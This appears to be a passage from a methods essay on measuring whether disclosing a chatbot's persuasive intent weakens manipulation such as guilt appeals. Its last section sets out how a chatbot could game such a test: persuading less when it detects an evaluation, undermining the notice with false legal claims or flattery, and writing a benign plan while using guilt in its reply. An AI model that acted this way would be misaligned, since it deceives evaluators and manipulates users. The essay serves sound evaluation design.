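Influence can change what people do more than it changes what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In their second study, persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Across eight strategies, the effect on support for a petition did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion, but every other strategy, including one that made people anticipate regret, had a larger estimated effect on signing.

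In the surgical-centre experiment, appealing to evidence might therefore win more support than appealing to guilt, even if the guilt appeal gets more people to sign. If disclosure removed guilt's effect on opinion but people kept signing, researchers who measured only opinion would wrongly conclude that people had escaped the influence.

A real petition also lets researchers measure whether people keep or reverse their decision. After the conversation, the researchers reveal the technique and ask signers whether they want to withdraw their names. They compare the withdrawal rate with that of people who signed after an unrelated chat. The researchers would have to hold the signatures until everyone had decided, so that nobody's name reached the campaign through manipulation. They also need to test the stakes in advance. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their choice between a book and cash,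 almost everyone took $2, so they lowered the offer to $1.

The researchers should also test whether people's beliefs are accurate. They could mix true statements from the conversation with plausible false ones the chatbot never made, and ask participants whether each is true. As with training in spotting fake news, they should check whether people get better at telling the two apart or just reject more of both.

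A follow-up a month later, with no reminder of the notice, would show whether the drop lasts or fades through a sleeper effect. Everyone needs a debriefing before then because leaving people under the influence of guilt for a month would be hard to justify, although the debriefing will weaken the comparison. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

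### Reporting the result

A risk assessor should report the size of both effects before giving any verdict. For the invented results, the report might state that each technique raised support by 12 points under a neutral notice, and that the intent notice reduced the effect of evidence by 6 points and the effect of guilt by 10. The 4-point difference between these reductions would have a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 6.4. The assessor could fairly conclude that guilt depended more than evidence did on people not having the chatbot's aim in mind. The assessor shouldn't write that the evidence chatbot "passed", because an influence can survive disclosure and still be manipulative.

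If the difference had been 1 point, with an interval from −1.4 to 3.4, the report should have said that the study found no clear difference but could not rule out one of up to 3.4 points. If guilt had not influenced anyone under the neutral notice, the study would have been uninformative about guilt.

The report should quote the notice in full and state when participants saw it and what percentage could recall it. It should also state how often the chatbot uses the tactic without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so the frequency of a tactic and its effect should be reported separately. A chatbot that uses guilt in one conversation in a thousand poses a different risk from one that uses it in half of its conversations, even if the tactic is equally effective each time.

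A result for one model may not hold for another. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same instruction to persuade with information. In their first experiment, the instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 18.5 to 19.2. An assessor should therefore name the version tested and repeat the experiment after a major update.

### A chatbot that expects disclosure

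A model that detects the test could pass without becoming more honest, most simply by persuading less when people get no notice. Suppose a chatbot can move people 12 points without disclosure and 6 points with it. If it detects the experiment and moves the undisclosed group only 7 points, the drop shrinks from 6 points to 1, and the share of the effect that survives disclosure rises from 0.5 to 0.86. Its effect on users outside the experiment stays the same. Hiding the assigned notice from the model makes this harder, because the model then can't single out the undisclosed group.

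The chatbot could also undermine the notice, for example by telling people that the law makes every chatbot display such warnings, or by praising them for being too independent to need one. Assessors would miss this if they only tested a chatbot that has no information about the notice, so they need another group in which it does have that information, as it would in ordinary use.

If the notice takes its labels from the model's own plan, the model could write "give waiting times" in the plan and then use guilt in the reply. Assessors can catch this by having a sample of replies coded by people who haven't seen the plan. They should also compare the test transcripts with conversations from ordinary use. If guilt appears in 2% of replies during the test and 20% outside it, assessors can infer little about the chatbot people use from the drop measured in the test.
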